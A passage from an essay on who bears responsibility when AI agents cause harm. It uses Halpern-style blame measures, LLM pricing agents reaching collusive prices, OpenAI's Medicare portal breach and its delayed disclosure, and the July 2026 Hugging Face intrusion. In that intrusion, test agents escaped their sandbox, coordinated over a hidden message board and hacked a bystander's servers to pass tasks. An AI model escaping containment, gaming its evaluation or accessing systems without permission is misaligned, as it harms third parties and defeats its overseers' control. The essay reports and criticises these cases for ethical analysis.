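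That is logically correct. If an owner knows their dog likes to chase cyclists, describing the dog's motive makes the owner look worse for letting it off the lead. The psychological worry still has some support. Carro and Lagnado cite research by Joo, who found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. Calling an agent a tool can also help a company avoid blame, because the company can then say that nobody expects a tool to break into another firm's computers.

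Statements about an agent's aims are most useful when they help predict what it will do, and anyone who makes them should also say who could have stopped the agent. Olson writes that OpenAI noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. If that is right, it counts against the company whether or not its agents wanted anything.

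## Dividing responsibility when several agents act together

Neither firm's agent could have brought down the clinic's page alone, and each operator can say it thought the other's agent would probably run slow. If these were complete excuses, nobody would have to answer for the 40 patients' lost bookings. When many people contribute to a result, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

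### Causes that combine

Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition of cause that copes with several contributors. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, an act or a set of acts is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The acts and the outcome both happened.
2. If the acts had been different, and certain other facts had stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened.
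3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The clause about other facts, applied earlier to the postponed repairs, also covers people waiting in reserve. For example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have shattered it if she hadn't. Billy did not throw, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle would not have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. Similarly, a firm can't deny causing an outage by pointing out that a competitor was ready to cause the same one.

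In the clinic example, the page would have worked if either agent had run slowly. Each fast run is therefore an actual cause of the outage, even though neither would have caused it alone.

Now suppose a third firm sends an agent with the same two speeds. Even when all three agents run slow, the page receives 900 requests a minute, just under its limit of 1,000.

| Agents running fast | Requests a minute | Booking page |
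|---|---|---|
| none | 900 | works |
| one | 1,200 | fails |
| two | 1,500 | fails |
| three | 1,800 | fails |

If all three agents run fast, slowing down one or two of them would not save the page. Only the three runs together meet the conditions for being an actual cause, so each run is just part of a cause. Each operator can truthfully say that its own choice made no difference.

### Why individual scores can be too low

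An operator who knows that the other two agents will run fast adds nothing to the chance of an outage, and so scores zero on the formula for individual blame. The other two operators also score zero.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem in a story about fishermen who destroy the stock they all depend on. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) add numbers to the story in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that ten others will overfish, so he does too. His belief seems reasonable, since the others do overfish as he predicted.

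The scores can be very small. Suppose each fisherman thinks that every other fisherman has an independent 20% chance of overfishing. His choice matters only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish, which has about a 0.17% chance of happening. Even if he would lose nothing by holding back, his blame is only 0.0017. The scores of all 100 fishermen add up to 0.17, although each thought the fish were more than 99% likely to die.

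### Scoring the group and sharing out the blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest looking at the fishermen as a single agent, which could easily have fished less. Friedenberg and Halpern turn this suggestion into a measure with the same form as the one for individuals:

group blameworthiness = *δ* × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here *δ* is how much less likely the harm would have been if the group had coordinated on an alternative, and *c* is the extra cost of doing so, counting both the effort of coordinating and the members' total cost of acting differently. If the group could have brought about the same change in several ways, we use the one with the lowest cost. We then take the highest score across all the alternatives. Fishermen who share no language deserve little blame as a group because they could hardly have coordinated, but they would deserve much more if they could have agreed on a fine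 for overfishing, whether or not they wanted one.

Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide the group's score among its members. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for sharing the benefits of cooperation. A member's share is the average amount they add to the score when members join the group one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining. This is the only method that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the group's score, renaming the members doesn't change their shares, and a member who adds more to every group in one situation than in another gets at least as large a share in the first.

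For the two firms, we keep *N* at 40 and consider only fast and slow runs. Suppose the judge uses the beliefs of someone who knew that both agents would run fast. The outage was then certain, and either firm could have prevented it by giving up 10 bookings' worth of time. Each firm alone scores (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. The pair also scores 0.75, because only one of them needs to run slow to prevent the outage. Whichever firm joins first adds 0.75 and the other adds nothing, so each firm's share is 0.375.

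Each firm scored only 0.15 by the individual formula, but that score used the firm's own estimate that the other agent had a 20% chance of running fast. On that estimate the pair could not score more than 0.2, because a score can't exceed the believed chance of harm. The individual and pair scores are comparable only if they use the same beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs to use, but suggest either one member's or those that society thinks a reasonable person should have. Judging the firms as if they had been certain would be harsh, although each knew about the other and could have asked how fast its agent would run.

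The method makes more difference when there are three firms. They prevent the outage only if all three use the slow run, at a total cost of 30.

| Score if everyone knew that all the agents would run fast | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 0.75 | 0 |
| Any two firms | 0.75 | 0 |
| All three firms | | 0.25 |
| Each firm's share | 0.375 | 0.08 |

The three firms now share some blame, whereas the individual formula gave them none. But 0.25 seems too low a score for the group. We chose 40 as roughly the largest sacrifice we would blame *one* firm for refusing to make, but here three firms would split the sacrifice. If we could expect each firm to give up as much as 40, *N* for the group should be 120. The group then scores 0.75 and each firm 0.25.

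Even a member who acted well can receive a share of the responsibility. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, all seven members of a committee think a bill should pass, but it fails because five vote no for reasons of their own. Members could have pressed one another to vote yes. A member who votes no has a score of 0.073, and one with the same beliefs who votes yes still has 0.022, since she could have done more to persuade the others. A fourth firm that ran its agent slowly, but knew what the others were planning and kept quiet, would be in a similar position to the member who voted yes.

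The shares depend only on probabilities and costs, not on intention. If firm B wanted the outage and firm A was just in a hurry, both would still get 0.375. The philosopher David Cooper raised a deeper objection in 1968, that a group's responsibility can't always be divided among its members. He compared it to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient contributes a definite part of it. His comparison works better for a committee whose members talked each other into a bad decision than for traffic, where we can count each agent's requests. But counting requests doesn't show that blame is a fixed amount, divided into smaller shares as more people take part.

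### Many hands, one harm

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. He was dissatisfied with blaming either whoever is at the top or the institution as a whole, because both approaches can obscure what particular officials did. He argued for holding individuals responsible for their own contributions, unless ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

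This is harder to apply when a contribution makes no difference by itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, each with a shot that would have killed him on its own. Neither makes him worse off, yet it would be absurd to say that neither acted wrongly. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The set includes only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which excludes an uninvolved passer-by. This restriction resembles the third condition in the definition of an actual cause, and it picks out all three firms in the larger clinic example.

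Parfit explains how firm A's fast run could be wrong, but firm A may still ask what it should have done. With the other two agents running fast, a slow run would have taken firm A ten minutes longer and helped no patient. Frank Jackson argued in 1987 that a group can act wrongly even though each member does the right thing given what the others are doing. For example, drivers in heavy traffic may all be going too fast, even though any driver who slowed down alone would cause a crash. On this view, the three firms together should have run their agents slowly, but it doesn't follow that firm A should have done so alone.

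Individualists reply that only individuals can deserve blame. H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that nobody can be morally responsible for what another person does. His view is hard to accept for a company, which can change its rules when people criticise it. It is much more plausible for three firms that have never met, because nobody can receive the complaint that "they" should have run slow.

The complaint makes sense if we take it to be about what each firm could have done. Firm A could have asked the others to take turns, warned the clinic, or offered to run slowly if the others did too. If it tried and they refused, it has a good answer to anyone who blames it for the outage, but not if it was glad that their haste made its own harmless.

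Agents can sometimes avoid a joint harm without communicating. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) distinguishes bringing about an outcome, allowing it, and being part of a coalition that brings it about. Its planning agents check in advance whether a plan could make them responsible in one of these ways. The paper shows that by minimising this risk, agents can often guarantee that the harm does not happen, in some cases even when no single agent could guarantee it.

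One example is a self-driving vehicle approaching a junction without knowing whether another vehicle has already crossed. A collision happens only if both move at once. If a vehicle must not risk contributing to a collision, it has to wait. If both vehicles follow this rule, they won't collide, but they may wait for each other indefinitely. At the clinic, the equivalent rule makes every agent run slowly and finish only ten minutes later. Uncertainty about the other agents is therefore a reason for caution, and it does little to excuse an operator who took no precautions.

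### Cooperating, competing and sharing a resource

How much we can expect of the members of a group depends on how easily they could have coordinated. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems of agents governed by one organisation, systems in which several organisations have agreed on common rules, and open systems where agents interact with no central authority.

When one organisation runs all the agents, as OpenAI did at Hugging Face, it can coordinate them by changing its own instructions, so dividing its blame by the number of agents would make no sense. Separate firms that agree on a harmful plan are in a similar position, because each has adopted the whole plan. If A and B had arranged to take the page down together, each would be responsible for more than its own 600 requests.

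The firms in the clinic example share only a resource. They have no conflict or common project, and a limit on traffic would suit both fairly well. In a marketplace with agreed rules, whoever sets the rules can impose such a limit on everyone. If that body knew about the problem and did nothing, it deserves some of the blame. On the open web, each operator has to take more of the precautions itself.

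A group measure that assigns blame for failing to coordinate can't be applied to every group in the same way. Coordination would have protected the clinic's patients, but competitors sometimes have good reason not to coordinate. For example, sellers who coordinate on prices often harm buyers.

### Side effects that appear only in the total

The doctrine of double effect applies to one person's act and plan, which makes it too lenient when harm results only from several agents' combined actions. In the version with three firms, suppose each operator knows that the other two agents will run fast. Running its own agent fast then gains 10 bookings' worth of time and adds no lockouts. The aim is innocent, and the patients' failure to book is neither an end nor a means. Since the run adds no harm, it seems to pass the proportionality test too.

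Across the three runs, patients lose 40 bookings and the firms gain only 30. If one firm had sent all three agents, its decision would have failed even a simple comparison of gains and losses. The doctrine would therefore allow three firms to send one agent each but forbid one firm to send all three.

A defender of double effect can avoid this by applying the proportionality test to the combined acts whenever someone knows, or should know, that theirs is one of several. Firm A would have to ask whether the time saved on 30 bookings justifies locking out 40 patients. This prevents firm A from citing the other firms' runs to count its own harm as zero, which each of the others could also do. A critic will object that the test holds firm A to account for what other firms choose, but it doesn't attribute their runs to firm A.

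### Pricing agents that never agreed

Pricing software can also harm buyers through the combined effect of separate decisions. Assad and others, whose research on German petrol stations Lee (2026) cites in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that in places with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software. If buyers are entitled to a competitive price, the stations' decisions to adopt the software harmed them only in combination.

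Agents built on language models can set high prices without years of learning in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting cooperation or mentioning that its competitor was a machine. The agents could not exchange messages, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. The researchers report similar results with the newer GPT-5.2.

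A small change in the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose. Some instructions repeated the importance of profit, while others mentioned selling more by charging less than the competitor. Agents given the first wording set clearly higher prices, earned profits close to those of a monopoly, and wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more.

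Buyers' complaint against these agents is that no seller offered a competitive price. One seller can't bring this about alone, because buyers can go to any other seller that charges less. The agents' extra profit comes from buyers, but that doesn't by itself show that the agents use buyers as a means, since every seller profits from what buyers pay, and buyers normally agree to that.

Even so, a seller's excuse is weaker than a fisherman's. In Lee's simulated market of four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and a monopolist would charge 2.05. A seller that drops to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 raises its profit for that round from 0.20 to 0.34. It can immediately offer buyers a lower price without anyone's cooperation, and gain by it until the others respond. We don't usually think a shop has a duty to undercut its competitors, but a firm that chooses an agent *because* it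 will avoid undercutting them is relying on high prices across the market and can't blame those prices on its competitors.

Operators have a good deal of influence over the result. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and compared their prices with the competitive level:

| Sellers' agents | Price above the competitive level |
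|---|---|
| Two that aim at short-term profit | about 0% |
| Two that aim at long-term profit | 22% |
| One of each | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data on competitors' prices | 7% |
| Three that aim at long-term profit | 36% |
| Five that aim at long-term profit | 3% |

In a different simulated market, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices depended heavily on what information agents received and how they set prices. Agents that set a new price every round after reading the full history, including competitors' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that read summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An operator may therefore have made the decision that mattered when it chose the setup, even if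 it read neither its own agent's instructions nor those of competing agents.

These are laboratory markets with invented customers, so they can't show how often real shops' agents behave this way. But operators have been warned about this kind of harm. A firm can't plausibly call high prices unforeseeable if it now tells an agent only to maximise long-term profit, shows it every competitor's prices and never checks what it charges.

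Dividing the blame between sellers is harder when their agents behave differently. Lee ran the market with the cheapest versions of four companies' models, 20 times for each combination. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT agents captured none of it, but buyers did not benefit. The GPT agents' average price was 2.62, which was high enough to drive customers away and hurt the sellers too.

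In mixed markets, Gemini always opened with the highest price, and the others tended to settle slightly below it. DeepSeek earned the most, then Claude, then Gemini, so the seller that did most to raise prices gained less than those that followed it. We would therefore blame the followers most if we divided blame by profit, but Gemini's operator if we divided it by who raised the price.

A Shapley division would base each seller's share of responsibility on how much its agent adds to the harm in different combinations. Lee's results suggest a larger share for Gemini's operator, since markets that combined Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek were more profitable than the average of markets using either model alone. But with only 20 runs for each combination, these differences were not statistically significant after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons. The sellers that followed Gemini's high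 price also share responsibility, because that price would not have hurt buyers much if another seller had offered a competitive one.

Competition law generally requires an agreement between sellers, which these agents never made, so Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion." Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm buyers whatever process produced them. They are right about the harm, but blame still depends on what each firm knew and could have changed. A vendor that sells the same pricing agent to several competing shops can best find out whether the agents keep prices high, because it can run copies against one another before any customer pays. Each shop can at least compare its prices with its costs and ask why the gap has grown. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, as saying "'The model did it' is not compliance" about firms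 that can't explain their pricing technology.

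## What is owed to the bystander

It is easy to see why the victim of a wrongful harm is owed something, but when the harm was justified, it is less clear what the person who caused it has to make up for. Two cases about storms, one real and one invented, help to clarify this.

### A dock and a cabin

In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, as the wind reached fifty miles an hour. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up and replaced any line that broke or wore thin, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, and a jury put the damage at $500.

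The shipowner appealed. In *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had shown good judgment, but still made the owner pay. The judges compared the crew to a starving man who takes food to stay alive. He may be free of moral guilt, but he should pay for the food when he can.

The Minnesota Supreme Court also accepted that the damage was unavoidable in the sense that necessity requires. One witness thought the crew could have moved the ship into a slip, where at worst it would have run aground on soft mud. The court replied that people in a storm need only use ordinary prudence, and don't have to try every experiment that someone might suggest.

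The shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, or if the lines had snapped without anyone's carelessness. It had to pay because the crew deliberately held the ship in place, which saved the ship but damaged the dock. Judge Lewis dissented, reasoning that if the crew took due care, the damage was an inevitable accident and the owner was not at fault.

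Lewis's view is simpler, but it leaves the dock's owners to pay for the rescue of someone else's ship, which they could not have refused to shelter. Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam*, Vermont's highest court had held a dock owner liable because his employee untied a family's boat in a storm. If owners must let strangers use their property in an emergency, it seems fair for the strangers to pay for what they break.

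In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977), Joel Feinberg imagines a hiker caught in a blizzard in the mountains. She finds a locked cabin, breaks a window to get in, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks she is plainly justified but also plainly owes the owner compensation. He says she owes it because she infringed the owner's right but did not cancel it, much as the workman on the side track keeps his right.

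Feinberg's explanation handles failed rescues better than another explanation, that the hiker should pay because she gained at the owner's expense. Suppose the *Reynolds* had battered the dock all night and then sunk anyway. Its owner would have gained nothing, so under that other explanation the dock's owners would have no claim, although they would have lost just as much and had no say in the gamble.

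### The emergency at the clinic

In the emergency version of the clinic example, firm A's fast run was justified because it was the only way to get a sick customer an appointment worth 200 ordinary bookings. Suppose the page did fail and 40 patients could not book.

Firm A owes the patients something because its agent kept sending requests after some had failed, much as the crew kept replacing the ship's lines. From then on, the firm was getting the appointment at the patients' expense. The firm might instead compare itself to a ship whose lines snapped, since it took only a 20% risk of an outage and hoped to avoid one, but that comparison doesn't account for the requests its agent sent after the first failures.

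Firm A can easily afford to pay, since making up for all 40 lost bookings would still leave a gain of 160. Firm B's agent was only saving time, so B has no justification and should pay first. If B can't or won't pay, firm A shouldn't leave the patients with nothing, because they had no more connection to B than to A.

The customer got the appointment, but the firm chose how the agent would find it. The firm can also spread the cost of occasional outages over the fees of everyone who uses its service. The owner of the *Reynolds*, by contrast, both benefited from the decision and answered for the crew who made it.

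Money may not be the best way to make up for a lost booking. The firm probably can't find out who the 40 patients were, since most of them saw an error message and gave up. It could pay for the clinic to open for an extra hour or to staff its phones that evening.

An unjustified run stays unjustified even if the firm has to pay compensation. By firm A's estimate, the original fast run gained 10 bookings and would have cost an expected 8 in compensation, so a firm that had to pay might still have chosen it. The run was wrong anyway, because the agent could have slowed down when requests failed.

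### Who should bear bad luck?

The shipowner's crew chose to let the dock take the damage. In the earlier example, where a carefully limited run leaked patients' records, nobody made a similar choice, and perhaps nobody was to blame.

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued that people can be responsible without being at fault, according to a book review of his *Responsibility and Fault*. He tied responsibility to luck instead, on grounds of fairness. We take credit for our successes, although most of them depend partly on luck. Someone who accepts the winnings has in effect placed a bet, and should also accept the losses. Honoré thought that most competent people win more than they lose over time.

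The argument applies well to firms that run AI agents. If firm A makes its original fast run on five days, it gains 50 bookings' worth of time, but it should expect about one outage, in which patients would lose 40 bookings. If the patients, who had no chance of gaining anything, bear that loss, the firm keeps the 50 whether or not an outage happens. If the firm bears it, the firm still gains 10 on average.

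Requiring fault doesn't remove luck either. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* cites a 1970 study, previously used by Honoré, which found that a "good" driver in Washington, with no accident in five years, made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. So a driver who has to pay for an injury caused by a moment's inattention may be no more careless than drivers who injure no one.

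Critics object that liability without fault isn't moral responsibility. *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (Adams 2014) defends such responsibility for bad outcomes but also presents the objection that, because we can never rule out an accident frustrating our efforts, perhaps we should answer only for the efforts. On this view, making a blameless firm pay distributes costs, as a tax does, and is not a judgment of how the firm acted.

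Some defences of no-fault liability make it look like a mere policy. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, considers people who were not to blame for past emissions that harmed uninvolved others through climate change. She notes that philosophers usually justify making blameless people liable by pointing to social practices such as strict liability. This justification is little help if no such practice existed when the people acted.

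Honoré's view may also cover too much. According to the book review, it implies that we are always intervening in the world, by acting or by failing to act, and so are always responsible. That would include the patients who tried to book, since they added a little to the traffic too. The legal scholar Emmanuel Voyiakis assumes that institutions may demand repair only from a person whose agency has the right sort of connection with the accident. Choosing to run an agent for profit where it could hurt people who get none of the profit is a good candidate for that connection, but visiting a clinic's website to book an appointment is not.

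The critics are right that a blameless operator doesn't deserve blame, but it still owes the people its agent harmed more than money. Suppose a rich stranger compensated every patient whose records leaked. The patients would still want the operator to tell them what had happened and make sure it didn't happen again, and the stranger couldn't do either. The operator has a moral duty to do both because its agent did the harm.

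### Telling the victim

If Feinberg's hiker mended the window and replaced the food but left no note, the owner would have a reasonable complaint, because he wouldn't know who had been in his cabin, why, or whether they would be back.

Victims of AI agents depend on such a note more than most victims do, because they often can't discover the harm themselves. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's internal agents, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

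| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |

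The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or patients' records.

The delay has two parts, and they call for different criticism. For up to 54 days OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, so the criticism is that it wasn't watching closely enough. For at least 29 more days it knew and didn't tell the agency. The agency couldn't repair a flaw in its portal that it didn't know about, so OpenAI's silence left it at risk of another intrusion by somebody else who might have found the same flaw.

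Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he began with an apology and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had since learned that it was better to inform them even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

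There was some reason to wait for the facts, since a hasty warning may be wrong and OpenAI's search through the records of billions of runs could have produced many false alarms. But a first warning can be short. It needs to include only which system the agent entered, when, and whom to call. The details can follow, and the victim may be able to supply some of them.

Who gets the warning also matters. Asked why the company hadn't gone to ministers, Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). That is a natural mistake for engineers, but the company could arrange for an executive to fly to Sydney, so it could also have found a better contact than a public inbox.

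### Explaining, stopping and preventing a repeat

An explanation should cover the choices people made as well as the agent's steps. Services Australia needed to know how the agent got in, but the Australian public could also ask why OpenAI was running an internet-connected agent without the usual safeguards. The operator should also apologise, but only if it did wrong. In the emergency at the clinic, firm A can explain itself to the patients without claiming to regret its decision, whereas after the original run it would owe them an apology.

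If the harm is still going on, the operator's first duty is to stop it. The Medicare case shows that this duty depends on another, to monitor the agent, because an operator can't stop what it doesn't notice. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and tests, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this allowed the company to tell the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 83 days, though it is only one case and relies on the company's own account.

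To prevent a repeat, OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, which it says costs over $500,000 a day. It has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. The cost of the review is a sign that the company takes the duty seriously, but it also suggests that much of the agents' activity had gone unmonitored.

Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, since other people will use agents with worse intentions. But it was awkward coming from OpenAI, as it would be if the hiker told the cabin's owner to fit stronger shutters. Victims may be wise to protect themselves, but the cost of doing so is part of what the intruder has imposed on them.

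### How the law draws the same lines

Lawyers have rules for each of the mental states that matter in moral judgments about harm:

| Kind of law | What someone must prove about the defendant | Related moral idea |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime | that it intended the unauthorised access | intended acts |
| Negligence | that it failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm | foreseeable harm |
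| Strict liability | nothing about intention or care | bearing the bad luck of one's activity |
| Product liability | that its product was defective | what people may count on |

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. This requires an intent to gain access, but not an intent to cause harm. An AI agent may intend to gain access in the functional sense, but the law requires a person who intended it. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the agents' actions would probably have broken the Act if a human had performed them. It describes a similar gap in Britain, where the basic hacking offence also requires intent.

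Much can depend on finding the right person, as a ruling of August 2026 shows. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected, and a court ordered Perplexity to stop. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the appeal court lifted that order on 4 August. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It rejected a further request from Amazon in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

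The court relied partly on the route the data took. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, because everything passed through the user's browser. That may be the right way to read a statute about access, but it would be a poor test of moral responsibility, since a company can send instructions through a customer's browser and still know more than the customer about what its agent will do. The judges didn't claim it was such a test. They limited the ruling to this kind of access and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as negligence.

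A victim who sues for negligence doesn't have to show that anybody meant to break in. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, says such a claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Foreseeability is a problem here for the same reason as in ethics: people can often foresee the kind of harm but not how it will happen. Yao accepts that foreseeing the kind of harm may be enough to establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't show how to divide the fault between user and developer. California's AB 316 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

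Strict liability comes closest to Honoré's view. Product liability also does not require proof of carelessness, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective, which often depends on whether a safer design was reasonably available. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim from the manufacturer for injury, damaged property or lost data. A lost booking is none of these, so the clinic's patients would generally have no claim under the directive unless the delay had made them ill.

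In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports Hawley's slogan for it, "if you break it, you pay for it". Taken literally, the slogan describes strict liability, but the bill is narrower. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage, and developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. A developer that took every reasonable precaution could therefore owe nothing under the bill for damage its agent caused. The bill would close much of the gap left by the intent requirement, but the victim of a blameless accident would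 still need another law. Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) appeared.

### Contracts and people who never signed them

The senators want developers to pay, but at least one large AI provider has been shifting the cost to its business customers. Dickinson Wright, an American law firm, reports that the provider's updated terms make these customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

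This may be fair between the two companies. A customer who knows where its agent will work can often prevent harm more easily than the provider can, and it can refuse the terms, at least if another provider offers better ones. But the clinic's patients never agreed to those terms. Firm A and its provider can settle which of them will finally bear the cost, but they can't cancel the patients' claim, just as two friends who break a neighbour's window can't decide between themselves that the neighbour is owed nothing. For the claims it covers, the European directive bars a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

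The terms can still hurt people who never signed them. If a small firm accepts all the responsibility and its agent does more damage than the firm is worth, the victims have a good claim against a company that can't pay it. Meanwhile the provider, which could have paid, has less reason to make the agent safer. Keith's panellists discussed compulsory insurance as one remedy, modelled on the scheme for American nuclear power stations. They warned that AI risks would be hard to price, because the technology changes quickly and many companies' systems may share the same weakness. A single flaw could produce claims against hundreds of insured firms at once.

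## The intrusion at Hugging Face, judged step by step

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have each published an account, so this case offers more evidence than most.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI models can attack software. In each task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specific weakness in a practice program. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone and without internet access.

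Some agents could not solve their tasks and looked for another way to pass. They found that they could reach the internet through an internal service they all used, and later began using the same service as a message board. The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

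On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' access keys exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day, agents got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data and then to run the agents' commands. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

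The accounts differ on some details. OpenAI's technical report gives 14 working keys, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. Hugging Face could see only the receiving end of the attack, and at first described a single system of agents. Its later reconstruction, quoted by the blogger skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions and indicates that the intruders were inside for about two and a half days. The accounts also disagree about what the agents were looking for, which bears on whether the harm was a means to the agents' goal.

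### What Hugging Face lost

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords and keys that its services use. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen keys and began replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

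OpenAI adds that its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a private file from a user's account, and one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

Hugging Face could reasonably count on its private systems staying private, so the intrusion was a harm and not merely a lost benefit. The company lets strangers upload files and accepts that some will be bad, but it never agreed to let strangers run its servers. Its users were also bystanders, and Hugging Face advised them to replace their keys and check their accounts. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was another bystander, because the agents took over a machine the customer was renting and launched part of the attack from it.

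A consequentialist would measure the harm by adding up the staff time, the cost of repairs and the risk that somebody misuses the stolen data. If the agents had read one unimportant file and nobody had noticed, the total would be close to zero. A defender of double effect or a follower of Scanlon could still hold that Hugging Face had a right to keep strangers out. This disagreement doesn't affect the judgment of the actual intrusion, because it caused real harm, which Hugging Face's engineers worked around the clock to limit.

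### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI did not expect its agents to attack Hugging Face, but it had seen agents behave similarly for two months. The table is based on the chronology in OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes on the shared service, reached the internet without permission, and used exposed keys of Hugging Face users | An internal team noticed some of the messages and internet access late in the month |
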